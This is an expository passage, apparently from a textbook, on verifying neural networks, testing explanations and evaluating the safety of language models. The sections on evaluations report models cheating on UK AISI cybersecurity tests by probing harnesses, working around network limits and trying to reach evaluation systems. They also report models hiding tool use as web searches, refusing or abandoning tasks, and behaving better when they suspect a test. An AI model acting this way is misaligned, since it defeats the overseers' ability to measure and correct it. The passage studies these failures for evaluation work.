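1. Release x₁. If it becomes 0 the lender refuses, so x₁ stays in the explanation.
2. Release x₂. The lender still approves, so x₂ stays free.
3. Release x₃ as well. If x₂ and x₃ are both 0 the lender refuses, so x₃ stays in the explanation.

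The result is {x₁, x₃}. Releasing x₃ before x₂ would give {x₁, x₂}. In an image, each feature is a pixel, and the verifier usually checks only changes of up to ε to each released pixel. The explanation guarantees the label only for images in that perturbation set.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so this procedure requires 784 proofs. It finds a set from which no pixel can be removed, but another set may be smaller. Finding the smallest set is even harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that this is at least as hard as any problem in a class believed to lie above NP, even for networks that only sum functions of a few features each.

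*FAME* speeds up the search by releasing many pixels together. Pixels that are safe to release separately may not be safe to release together, as with x₂ and x₃ in the loan example. *FAME* therefore uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate the most each pixel could reduce the margin. If the guaranteed margin is 0.5 and four pixels could reduce it by up to 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3, *FAME* can release the first three, which together reduce it by at most 0.45. It then recalculates the bounds and tries again. The table compares *FAME* with VeriX+, an earlier tool that uses an exact verifier, by the average number of features in an explanation and the time to find it.

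| Network | VeriX+ | *FAME* |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s |

*FAME* was faster on all four networks but found a larger explanation on one. Its explanations may contain pixels that an exact verifier could still remove.

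The verifier times out on larger networks, and any pixel it cannot decide has to stay in the explanation. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, list these undecided pixels separately from those with a counterexample. They also let undecided pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In a small network with nine features, the older procedure returned features 6, 7 and 9, two of them only because of timeouts. The new procedure found counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9 and marked 7 as undecided.

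The method was tested on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, trained to be easy to verify. Averaged over three images, an explanation took 74 minutes to compute and contained 457 of the 784 pixels, 207 of which had a counterexample. Computing an explanation under the older definition took four hours and produced no counterexamples. An explanation that covers more than half of the image is correct but hard to read, although in one example the pixels with counterexamples showed how the digit could turn into another.

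*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) shortens explanations by using concepts that a vision network has learned, such as a wheel or a beak, instead of pixels. Its explanations are minimal and sufficient, provided that the analysed layer is linear and its inputs are bounded. A person still has to work out what each concept means, and one neuron may mix several concepts.

### Testing heat maps

For larger networks, people mostly rely on faster methods that colour the pixels of an image by importance, often using the network's gradients. These heat maps come with no guarantee, so researchers have devised tests for them.

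One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer or all together. The network no longer recognises anything, so a map that describes what it learned should change completely. A related test trains the network on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in 2018. Such methods can produce a convincing outline of a bird from the edges in the photograph, whatever the network has learned. A method that gave every pixel a random score would also pass, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

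The result also depends on how the tester measures the change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares the ranking of the pixels and the directions of edges in the two maps. It avoids SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, since the score can stay high merely because both maps come from the same photograph.

Deletion tests remove features in order of their scores and record how quickly the output falls. If the map is right, removing the top pixels should lower the output most. The test can mislead when one feature can substitute for another. In the loan example, replacing the applicant's savings with a random value changes nothing while the guarantor remains, so removing one feature at a time would make the savings look unimportant. With images, the network may also react to the grey holes left by removed pixels, because a photograph with such holes is unlike anything in the training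 data.

Explanations are hard to check on ordinary photographs because nobody knows for certain which parts of the picture the network used. It may rely on the background, like the cow classifier in the previous section. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background gives no information about the shape, so a map that highlights it is wrong. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that in tests of this kind, a trained network may not have learned the rule built into the data. It therefore pairs its data with hand-built models whose behaviour is known from their weights, much as programmers write unit tests with known results.

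*Quantus*, an open-source Python toolkit, collects more than 35 such measures. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) groups them into six families: faithfulness to the model, robustness to small changes, sensitivity to randomisation, simplicity, location in the image, and agreement with mathematical axioms. It introduces MetaQuantus, which tests the measures themselves. A good measure's scores should change very little when the tester adds slight noise, but clearly when the disruption is large.

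The measures can give high scores for different properties. A heat map with a single bright pixel scores very well for simplicity, even if it highlights the wrong pixel. *NObSP* (2026), which uses *Quantus*, concludes that no single measure is neutral between kinds of attribution method, and reports several measures. A developer who is free to choose the measure after seeing the results can probably find one that favours their preferred method.

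### Scoring internal analyses against known mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network computes its output. Much of this work looks for circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for one behaviour. A well-known circuit in a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Testing a method that finds circuits requires models whose mechanism is already known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making them by compiling a short program directly into a network's weights or by training an ordinary network to follow a chosen sequence of steps. Such models are simple, so a method that works on them may fail on a real one. *MIB* (2025) therefore compares methods across several tasks and language models. It found that features from sparse autoencoders, a popular way to split a network's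 activity into readable parts, were no better than raw neurons for locating a given variable inside a model.

The score used to judge a proposed circuit may be faulty. The usual score keeps the signals inside the circuit, replaces all the others with signals from a different prompt, and measures how closely the output matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that the replacement also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. To test the score, they made small edits to previously identified circuits and to benchmark circuits with known mechanisms, which let them compare candidates of equal size. They also examined the circuits that four discovery methods produced on four language-model tasks. Depending on the method, the usual score ranked the circuit with the worse behaviour higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A more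 powerful search would not correct this, since it would only find circuits that rank higher on the same faulty score.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that the field still lacks widely accepted benchmarks. It also leaves open whether an objectively correct mechanistic explanation always exists.

### From an analysis to a proved bound

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) evaluates an analysis of a model's internal workings by the minimum accuracy it helps to prove for that model. The models are one-layer transformers that read several numbers and output the largest.

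A model's exact accuracy can be proved without understanding how it works, by running it on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each further number multiplies the total by 64. Analysing how the model works can reduce this computation. If the model attends mainly to the largest number and then copies it to the output, a program can check these two steps separately and combine the results into a bound on accuracy across all inputs.

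A wrong analysis can produce a weak bound but not a false one, because the program checks every step against the weights. A better analysis gives a higher guaranteed accuracy and a shorter calculation, so researchers can use these two measures to compare explanations of the same model without relying on intuition.

The researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying. Small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covered were also a difficulty, because the proof has to allow for the worst case for each one, and these allowances add up. This problem would probably be far worse in a large model, which has many layers and kinds of component that the toy models lack.

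### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the person who reads it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for both groups, so any difference between them came from seeing the weights.

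People who saw the workings of a model with only two features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw the workings were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as when the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

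The participants were not property experts, and the model was much simpler than a neural network, so the result may not carry over to a radiologist using a heat map. But the explanation was completely accurate, so it would have passed any test of faithfulness to the model.

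## Test software for the safety of language models and agents

Before releasing a language model or an agent, developers need to know how often it does something harmful, so they run it on hundreds or thousands of tasks. Software called an evaluation harness presents the tasks, runs the model, and scores and records the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, and Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, develop an open-source harness called Inspect.

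### The parts of a harness

The documentation for *Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each sample in the dataset has an input and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and can range from a single question to an agent that works through many steps. The scorer compares the answer with the target.

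Agents also need tools and a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model's commands can't damage anything else. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the commands in. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* treats isolation as three separate choices: which tools the model gets, how hard it is to break out to the host machine, and which networks the model can reach. Testers can start with a Docker container, a lightweight kind of isolation, and move to a full virtual machine for high-risk tests.

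### One task from prompt to score

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, on a Linux machine. The example in Inspect's documentation runs like this:

1. Inspect starts a container and copies the challenge's files into it.
2. The model receives an instruction to explore the system and find the flag, with descriptions of two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python.
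3. The model replies with a command, for example to list the files. Inspect runs it in the container and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the output and chooses its next command. This continues until it submits an answer or the conversation reaches 30 messages.
5. The scorer marks the task as solved if the submitted answer contains the flag. After a wrong answer the model can try again, with three attempts in all.

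Each of these settings affects the result. A command and its output take up two messages, so the limit of 30 messages allows about 15 commands, and a failure may mean only that the model ran out of messages. The scorer looks for the target anywhere in the answer, which works for a long flag, but if the target were "4", the answer "14" would also pass. The standard scorers in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test framework, count an empty answer as wrong and record the reason. In a test of a dangerous skill, empty answers can make a model look safer than it is unless someone reads the recorded reasons.

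Inspect logs each run, including the settings, the model's messages, the tool calls and the scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* advises users to check first that the run finished, because interrupted runs also leave a log. If a reviewer corrects a score, Inspect can keep the old value with the reviewer's name and reason. Restarting an interrupted run from its log executes code named in the log, so an auditor should do this only with logs from a trusted source.

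### How precise a failure rate is

Suppose an agent fails 12 of 200 tasks, or 6%. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary between samples of tasks, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.06 × 0.94/200) ≈ 1.7%

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 2.7% to 9.3%.

This assumes that the tasks are unrelated, but test developers often write one scenario and then vary it. Say the 200 tasks are 50 scenarios in four versions each. Let ρ measure how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With m versions per scenario, the number of tasks effectively shrinks to

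n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Similarity ρ | Effective number of tasks | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.7% to 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.8% to 11.2% |
| 1 | 50 | −0.6% to 12.6% |

In the last row, the agent actually failed 3 of 50 scenarios, and the other 150 runs add no information. Inspect can correct for this if the developer specifies which tasks belong together.

The rough formula is unreliable when there are few failures, as the negative limit in the last row shows. With no failures, it gives an interval from 0 to 0. For pass-or-fail scores, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. For 200 unrelated tasks, the Wilson interval is 3.5% to 10.2% with 12 failures and 0 to 1.9% with none. Like the earlier sampling bounds, these limits apply to real use only if the tasks resemble it.

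Testers should compare two models' results task by task, because comparing only their intervals can hide a real difference. If a second model fails 20 of the same 200 tasks, its rough interval is 5.8% to 14.2%, which overlaps the first model's. But if those 20 include all 12 tasks that the first model failed, the models differ on only eight tasks, and the first model does better on all of them. If the models were equally good, all eight differences would favour the same model less than 1% of the time.

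Many tests run each task several times, and how they combine the results can reverse the conclusion. An agent that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent runs, but only a 3% chance of solving it every time. The chance of at least one success suits tests of dangerous skills, since an attacker may need only one, while the chance of success in every run suits tests of whether an agent reliably follows a safety rule.

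### When a model does the grading

A program can't use a formula to check for harm, as it can for a flag, so testers often use a language model as a grader, or judge. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test software, the tested model grades its own answers by default, so a tester who wants independent grades has to name another model. Testers can also use several graders and take the majority verdict.

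The earlier calculation for attack scanners, from a true rate to a measured one, also works in reverse. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 5% of good answers, and flags 10% of all answers. The true failure rate t then satisfies

0.90t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.10

This gives t = (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 5.9%. Almost half of the flagged answers are then good ones.

The correction depends on how accurately the two error rates were measured. If the tester measured the grader's 5% false-alarm rate on 100 answers that people had checked and found good, the Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Across that range, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 9% when the grader flags 10% of answers. When failures are rare, checking more of the grader's verdicts on good answers can therefore improve the estimate more than running more tasks.

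### Generating tests from a written description

Writing hundreds of realistic tests by hand is slow, and they go out of date when the product changes. Several tools now use language models to write the tests, including ASSERT, which Microsoft released in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, the developer describes the wanted and unwanted behaviour in ordinary language. ASSERT turns this description into a detailed list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can edit, and generates test cases for them. It then runs the agent and records its tool calls, and a judge gives each verdict along with the rule that supports it.

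Microsoft's example is a travel-planning agent that must not invent flight prices, agree to an itinerary over the user's budget or obey instructions hidden in search results. In five scenarios, the agent refused unnecessarily in two (40%) and violated the policy in three (60%). Reporting the two rates separately is useful because a developer who reduces one may increase the other. With so few scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval for the violation rate runs from 23% to 88%, so the example is more useful for showing the report format than for measuring the agent.

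In an internal study of five behaviours, ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those from a simpler generator, and separated strong models from weak ones more than four times as clearly. Microsoft's judges typically agreed with people on 80% to 90% of cases, while people agreed with each other on about 90%.

Agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare, as is overall accuracy in membership tests, because a judge that never flags anything would still agree with people on almost every case. Agreement also does not provide the two error rates needed for the correction above. Microsoft warns that vague descriptions produce vague tests and that ASSERT's results are not a compliance certificate.

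Bloom, a tool from Anthropic's research programme, measures one behaviour at a time, such as sabotage or flattering a user's delusions. It works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025). A model reads the description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, simulates the user and the tools in each conversation, and scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

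Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom can detect unusual behavior by instructing models to behave in ten odd ways, such as promoting themselves. Bloom clearly separated these models from ordinary ones in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. They also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts similarly, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. The developers had tuned the judge's instructions partly on Opus 4.1's mistakes, so a new judge may do worse.

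Petri explores more broadly and helps researchers find behaviours that they can then measure with Bloom. A researcher gives a short instruction to an auditor model, which builds the situation and talks to the tested model. In one example, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator. Files in the system reveal that managers will shut down AI systems that prefer expensive treatments, and the tested model can switch off the monitoring. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

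Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports several weaknesses in the judges. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. The average scores also depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour at all, so Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare models rather than as absolute rates.

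Test results also depend on which model conducts the test. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the scores of an altered model and the ordinary one differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 led the conversations, compared with about 6 when other models led them. A low score may therefore mean only that the testing model was poor at bringing out the behaviour.

Anthropic has used Petri to test every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company gave the tool to Meridian Labs so that no AI developer controls it (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

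### Answers the model already has

A test score measures a model's skill only if the model has to work out the answers. Suppose a model can solve half of 100 test questions, but its training data included 20 of the questions with their answers. It gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. Gupta and colleagues mention this risk as a weakness of hand-made tests. Newly generated scenarios and private test sets reduce the risk, but neither helps if the model finds the answers during the test.

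The UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests by running five models 475 times each. All five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They searched the internet for solutions, worked around network restrictions or probed the evaluation software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats these as lower limits because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

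The rates count attempts, so they do not show how much cheating raised the scores. Asking the models afterwards helped little because they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Reviewers have to use the logs to separate honest solutions from shortcuts.

A configuration error made one model's task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but it shows why testers have to restrict network access as well as the sandbox, since a model that can change its own score invalidates the test.

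### Faulty harnesses and models that barely try

Test harnesses have bugs, like other software. The UK AI Security Institute's recent release notes for its Inspect harness list a fix for a bug that dropped some tasks' sandbox events from the logs while another task was suppressing its own. A reviewer checking those logs for cheating could have missed part of the evidence.

Users also introduce errors. When a task runs several times, Inspect averages the main score but not the extra information stored with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns that a custom measure that reads its values from this extra information will be wrong whenever a task runs more than once. The error is easy to miss because the result still looks plausible. Running the harness on a few tasks with known results, including some that should fail, is an easy way to catch it.

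Weak elicitation means that a test did not bring out what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute found a severe case when it examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model had ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, mainly by entering its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness marked each refusal as a wrong flag, so the score did not distinguish refusal from failure.

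The institute concluded that it could not judge the model's abilities on tasks the model had not attempted. This matters for safety because a user who gets around the refusals may find the model much more capable than the tests showed. Three other models stopped working on some tasks after a first try and wrote long messages declaring the tasks impossible. Different instructions might have kept them working. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

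All of this was visible in the transcripts but not in the success rates. Many transcripts run to more than 10,000 words, so reading every one is impractical. The institute instead read a sample manually and searched automatically for features such as refusals, unusual lengths and missing tool calls.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it is aware that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models secretly acted harmfully more often when researchers suppressed this awareness, and less often when they strengthened it. Tests can therefore overstate how safe a model is. A model might also hide dangerous skills by deliberately doing badly when tested for them.

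According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Apollo Research (2026) expects this awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding it.

Generated tests contain many clues that the model is being tested. In Petri's first version, the auditor's messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users' messages and contained almost six times as many questions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves. Together they reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47% on Claude models, counting only suspicion that the models put into words. The changes also made the opportunities for misbehaviour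 less obvious, and some models missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour does not necessarily mean that a model is safer.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a newer component that tests a model inside real coding software such as Claude Code, using the software's actual instructions and tools. In a related experiment on forbidden shortcuts, Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. The auditor's conversations were then judged more realistic than real ones in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which the tested model took shortcuts did not change significantly. Test awareness may have little effect on this behaviour, or the conversations may still have been too artificial, since perfect imitations would be judged more realistic about half the time.

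### What tests have predicted about released models

OpenAI has compared test results with the behaviour of the models it later released. Its usual tests reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared these with a simulation based on ordinary use:

1. Take random recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and cut each one after a message from the user.
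2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use a grader to count each kind of misbehaviour.
4. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance. The simulation was correct in 12 of 13. A model can respond better to difficult prompts while its everyday behaviour gets worse.

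Predicting the actual rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8.

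The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

Because the same grader produced both the predictions and the outcomes, any misbehaviour it consistently misses is absent from both. The study therefore shows how well tests predict the grader's classifications, which may differ from what people would find. The simulation avoided much of the problem of test awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of the traditional tests.

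Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change outside systems. OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls, a model judging whether runs were simulated or real did little better than chance.

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would still happen 500 times daily. Developers therefore need difficult prompts and deliberate attacks to find rare but severe failures, even though such tests predict everyday rates poorly.

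Outside auditors lack access to a company's private conversations, but they can run a similar simulation on public ones. With 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

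## Combining tools into a validation process

A proof or a test score is of limited use to an engineering team unless the team knows which requirement it supports, which version of the network it applies to, and whether it still matters once the network is part of a larger system. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, published a worked example of a validation process that covers these points with its first software release of 2026. The example uses ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from earlier sections.

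### From network files to a test report

MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* leads through nine steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Import | 45 ONNX files | 45 MATLAB networks |
| 2. Local robustness | one network, one encounter, a range of speeds | "verified", "violated" or "unproven" |
| 3 and 4. Stability | one network, all or part of its input range | a map of regions where the advice provably stays the same |
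| 5. Ten properties | the networks and the contest's properties | 137 proofs, 47 violations, 2 timeouts |
| 6. Second verifier | one network and one property | a verdict from α,β-CROWN |
| 7. Network requirements | requirements, code, the results of step 5 | pass or fail for each requirement |
| 8. Simulation | the networks and a flight model | a closed-loop model of two aircraft |
| 9. System requirements | nine encounters | pass or fail for each, and a test report |

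An "unproven" verdict in step 2 can mean that the property holds or that it fails. In the example from MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an intruder approaches from the left and the network advises a weak right turn. CROWN proves that this advice stays the same if both speeds vary by 3%. At 8% the property still holds, but the verdict is "unproven". Either α-CROWN or splitting the intruder's speed range in two completes the proof. At 25% a separate search finds a counterexample where the network advises "clear of conflict". The intruder is then so slow that no turn is necessary, so the network is right and the requirement is too broad. The toolbox returns "violated" only if the network gives the same wrong label throughout the input range. If the property fails in only part of the range, the verdict is "unproven", and an engineer who doesn't run the search may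 never learn of the failure.

MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* divides one network's input range into 248,832 boxes. In 16 seconds, the toolbox proves that the advice is constant in 35.5% of them. The share can never reach 100%, because the advice has to change somewhere. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh* splits only the unproven boxes and covers 99% of a slice in which only two angles vary. The map shows a small island where the network advises a strong right turn, surrounded by areas of "weak right" and "clear of conflict". MathWorks recommends further analysis or retraining there. Checking a list of properties would probably have missed the island, since nobody would think to write a requirement about it.

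The toolbox's own verifier answers only one kind of question, whether a single label wins everywhere in a box. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* therefore adds layers that turn every other property into that question. Several properties need the highest of a group of scores, which a ReLU unit can compute:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

One new output is then the highest permitted score and another is the highest forbidden score. The property holds if the permitted score is always the higher of the two.

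Most of the 47 violations have an explanation. The second property accounts for 39 of them, and Katz and colleagues had already judged this behaviour acceptable. Six more concern the third and fourth properties, which forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. All six occur in the three networks used when the last advice was "clear of conflict" and the two aircraft will not reach the same height for at least a minute, so that advice may well be right. MathWorks follows the contest and applies these two properties to all 45 networks, whereas Katz and colleagues applied them to a subset. That leaves one violation each of the seventh and eighth properties for an engineer to investigate.

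In step 6, the commercial toolbox calls the academic verifier. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* rescales the network and the input box to the normalised values used in the contest, exports the network as an ONNX file, and passes the file and the box to α,β-CROWN with 17 settings taken from the verifier's contest configuration. The verdict on the sixth property agrees with step 5, but the two checks are not fully independent because both verifiers use CROWN's bounds.

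The rescaling also contains an error, an example of the embedding gap described earlier. Step 1 reverses the signs of all the scores because the toolbox expects the best advisory to have the highest score. The conversion in step 6 then subtracts the central value of 7.52 from the reversed scores instead of adding it. This shifts all five scores by the same amount, so it does not affect the sixth property, which only compares them. If an engineer reused the conversion for the first property, which has a fixed threshold of 1500, the threshold would be off by about 15.

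### Linking results to requirements

Step 7 connects the proofs to a list of requirements. In MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, each requirement has one mark for "implemented" and another for "verified". The requirement that a network take five inputs links to the line of code that sets this number. No line of code implements the ten properties, because the behaviour comes from training. MathWorks marks them as implemented "by justification", on the grounds that the networks are large enough to satisfy them. This is weak justification, because networks of the same size can also violate the properties, as step 5 showed.

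The tests for these properties read the results file from step 5, or a prepared file if the user skipped that step, instead of running a verifier. This saves time, but if somebody retrains a network and forgets to repeat step 5, the tests will report on the old one. A team can prevent this by storing a checksum of the network with every result and making the test fail if it doesn't match the current network.

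MathWorks' *Integrate ACAS Xu Neural Networks into Simulink* puts the networks into a model of two flying aircraft, with a monitor that rejects their advice when the inputs leave the permitted range. The flight model has low fidelity and suits only small aircraft near stable flight. In step 9, MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI System Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* runs nine encounters and checks that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. The system passes all nine tests even though the networks fail a quarter of their own tests, so someone must explain why those failures are acceptable.

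### An assurance case for one claim

That explanation belongs in an assurance case, which starts from a claim, lists the evidence, and states what must be true for the evidence to support the claim. For example, the claim might be that, in the airspace where the aircraft will fly, fewer than one encounter in 1,000 brings it within 500 feet of another aircraft.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes |
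|---|---|---|
| Proof of the ninth property | In one dangerous situation, the network always advises a strong left turn | The sensors are accurate, and the program on board computes the same function as the verified network |
| 3,000 random simulated encounters without a near miss | The rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | Real encounters resemble the sampled ones, and the flight model is accurate |
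| Nine chosen encounters, all passed | The networks, unit conversions and flight controls work together | The flight model is accurate, and other encounters reveal no new faults |

The proof and the nine encounters come from the MathWorks project, while the random sample is invented for this example.

Only the random sample supports the number in the claim, because somebody chose the nine encounters. Even with random encounters, nine passes would only put the failure rate below 29%. The nine encounters are still useful, since an error in converting metres to feet would probably show up in the first run. The proof gives no failure rate either, but it covers rare inputs that 3,000 samples could miss.

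A reviewer should also ask which assumptions the items share. The random sample and the nine encounters both depend on the flight model, so one error in it could invalidate both. A few flights with real aircraft would help reveal such an error, but another 3,000 simulated encounters would not. Some assumptions can be checked during flight. The monitor in step 8 checks the input range, but only for distance, because both speeds are constant in the simulation. On a real aircraft it would have to check all five inputs.

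Validators can easily choose a proof that looks relevant but isn't. The third property forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to help. The ninth property is better evidence because both aircraft are slow and at least 2,000 feet apart, which leaves more than six seconds before they could meet.

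### Industrial cases

Certification of ordinary aircraft software relies heavily on tracing each piece of code to a requirement and measuring how much of the code the tests run. Collins Aerospace, a large aircraft supplier, found that neither practice works for neural networks. Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no weight or layer corresponds to a particular requirement, and that tests reach 100% coverage of a network too easily for coverage to reveal unintended behaviour.

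Collins and the European aviation regulator, EASA, therefore examined whether formal methods could fill the gap. Their joint project, ForMuLA, ended in April 2023 and used as its test case a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so an error has less immediate consequences than it would in a system that steers the aircraft. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods could assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. It adds that the tools need further development before they scale to larger models, and it recommends no particular method or tool.

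Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how Collins did the checks. They could not prove a property for all possible inputs, so they proved it in a neighbourhood around each point of the test data. For efficiency, they combined bound propagation with a search for counterexamples in simulation. The proofs do not cover inputs between these neighbourhoods, and Kirov and colleagues leave bounding the resulting error to future work.

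*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a later method from Collins that covers the gaps for networks with few inputs. The method divides the whole input range into regions and proves for each that the network's error stays below a threshold. Where a proof fails, it generates more data and splits the region further. The resulting bound on the error for unseen inputs is proven, so it needs no confidence level. The method suits networks that replace a known calculation, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which replace a lookup table, because engineers can compute the right answer for any new input.

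Proofs have also found faults. Collins used the verifier Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. According to Cofer, the results confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but also revealed an unintended behaviour: it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a separate demonstration, Collins paired a network with a conventional backup planner. Software that predicts both aircraft's paths chose between the network's plan and the backup planner's. One scenario used a deliberately defective network. This design lowers the demands on the network, but the switching software must be correct.

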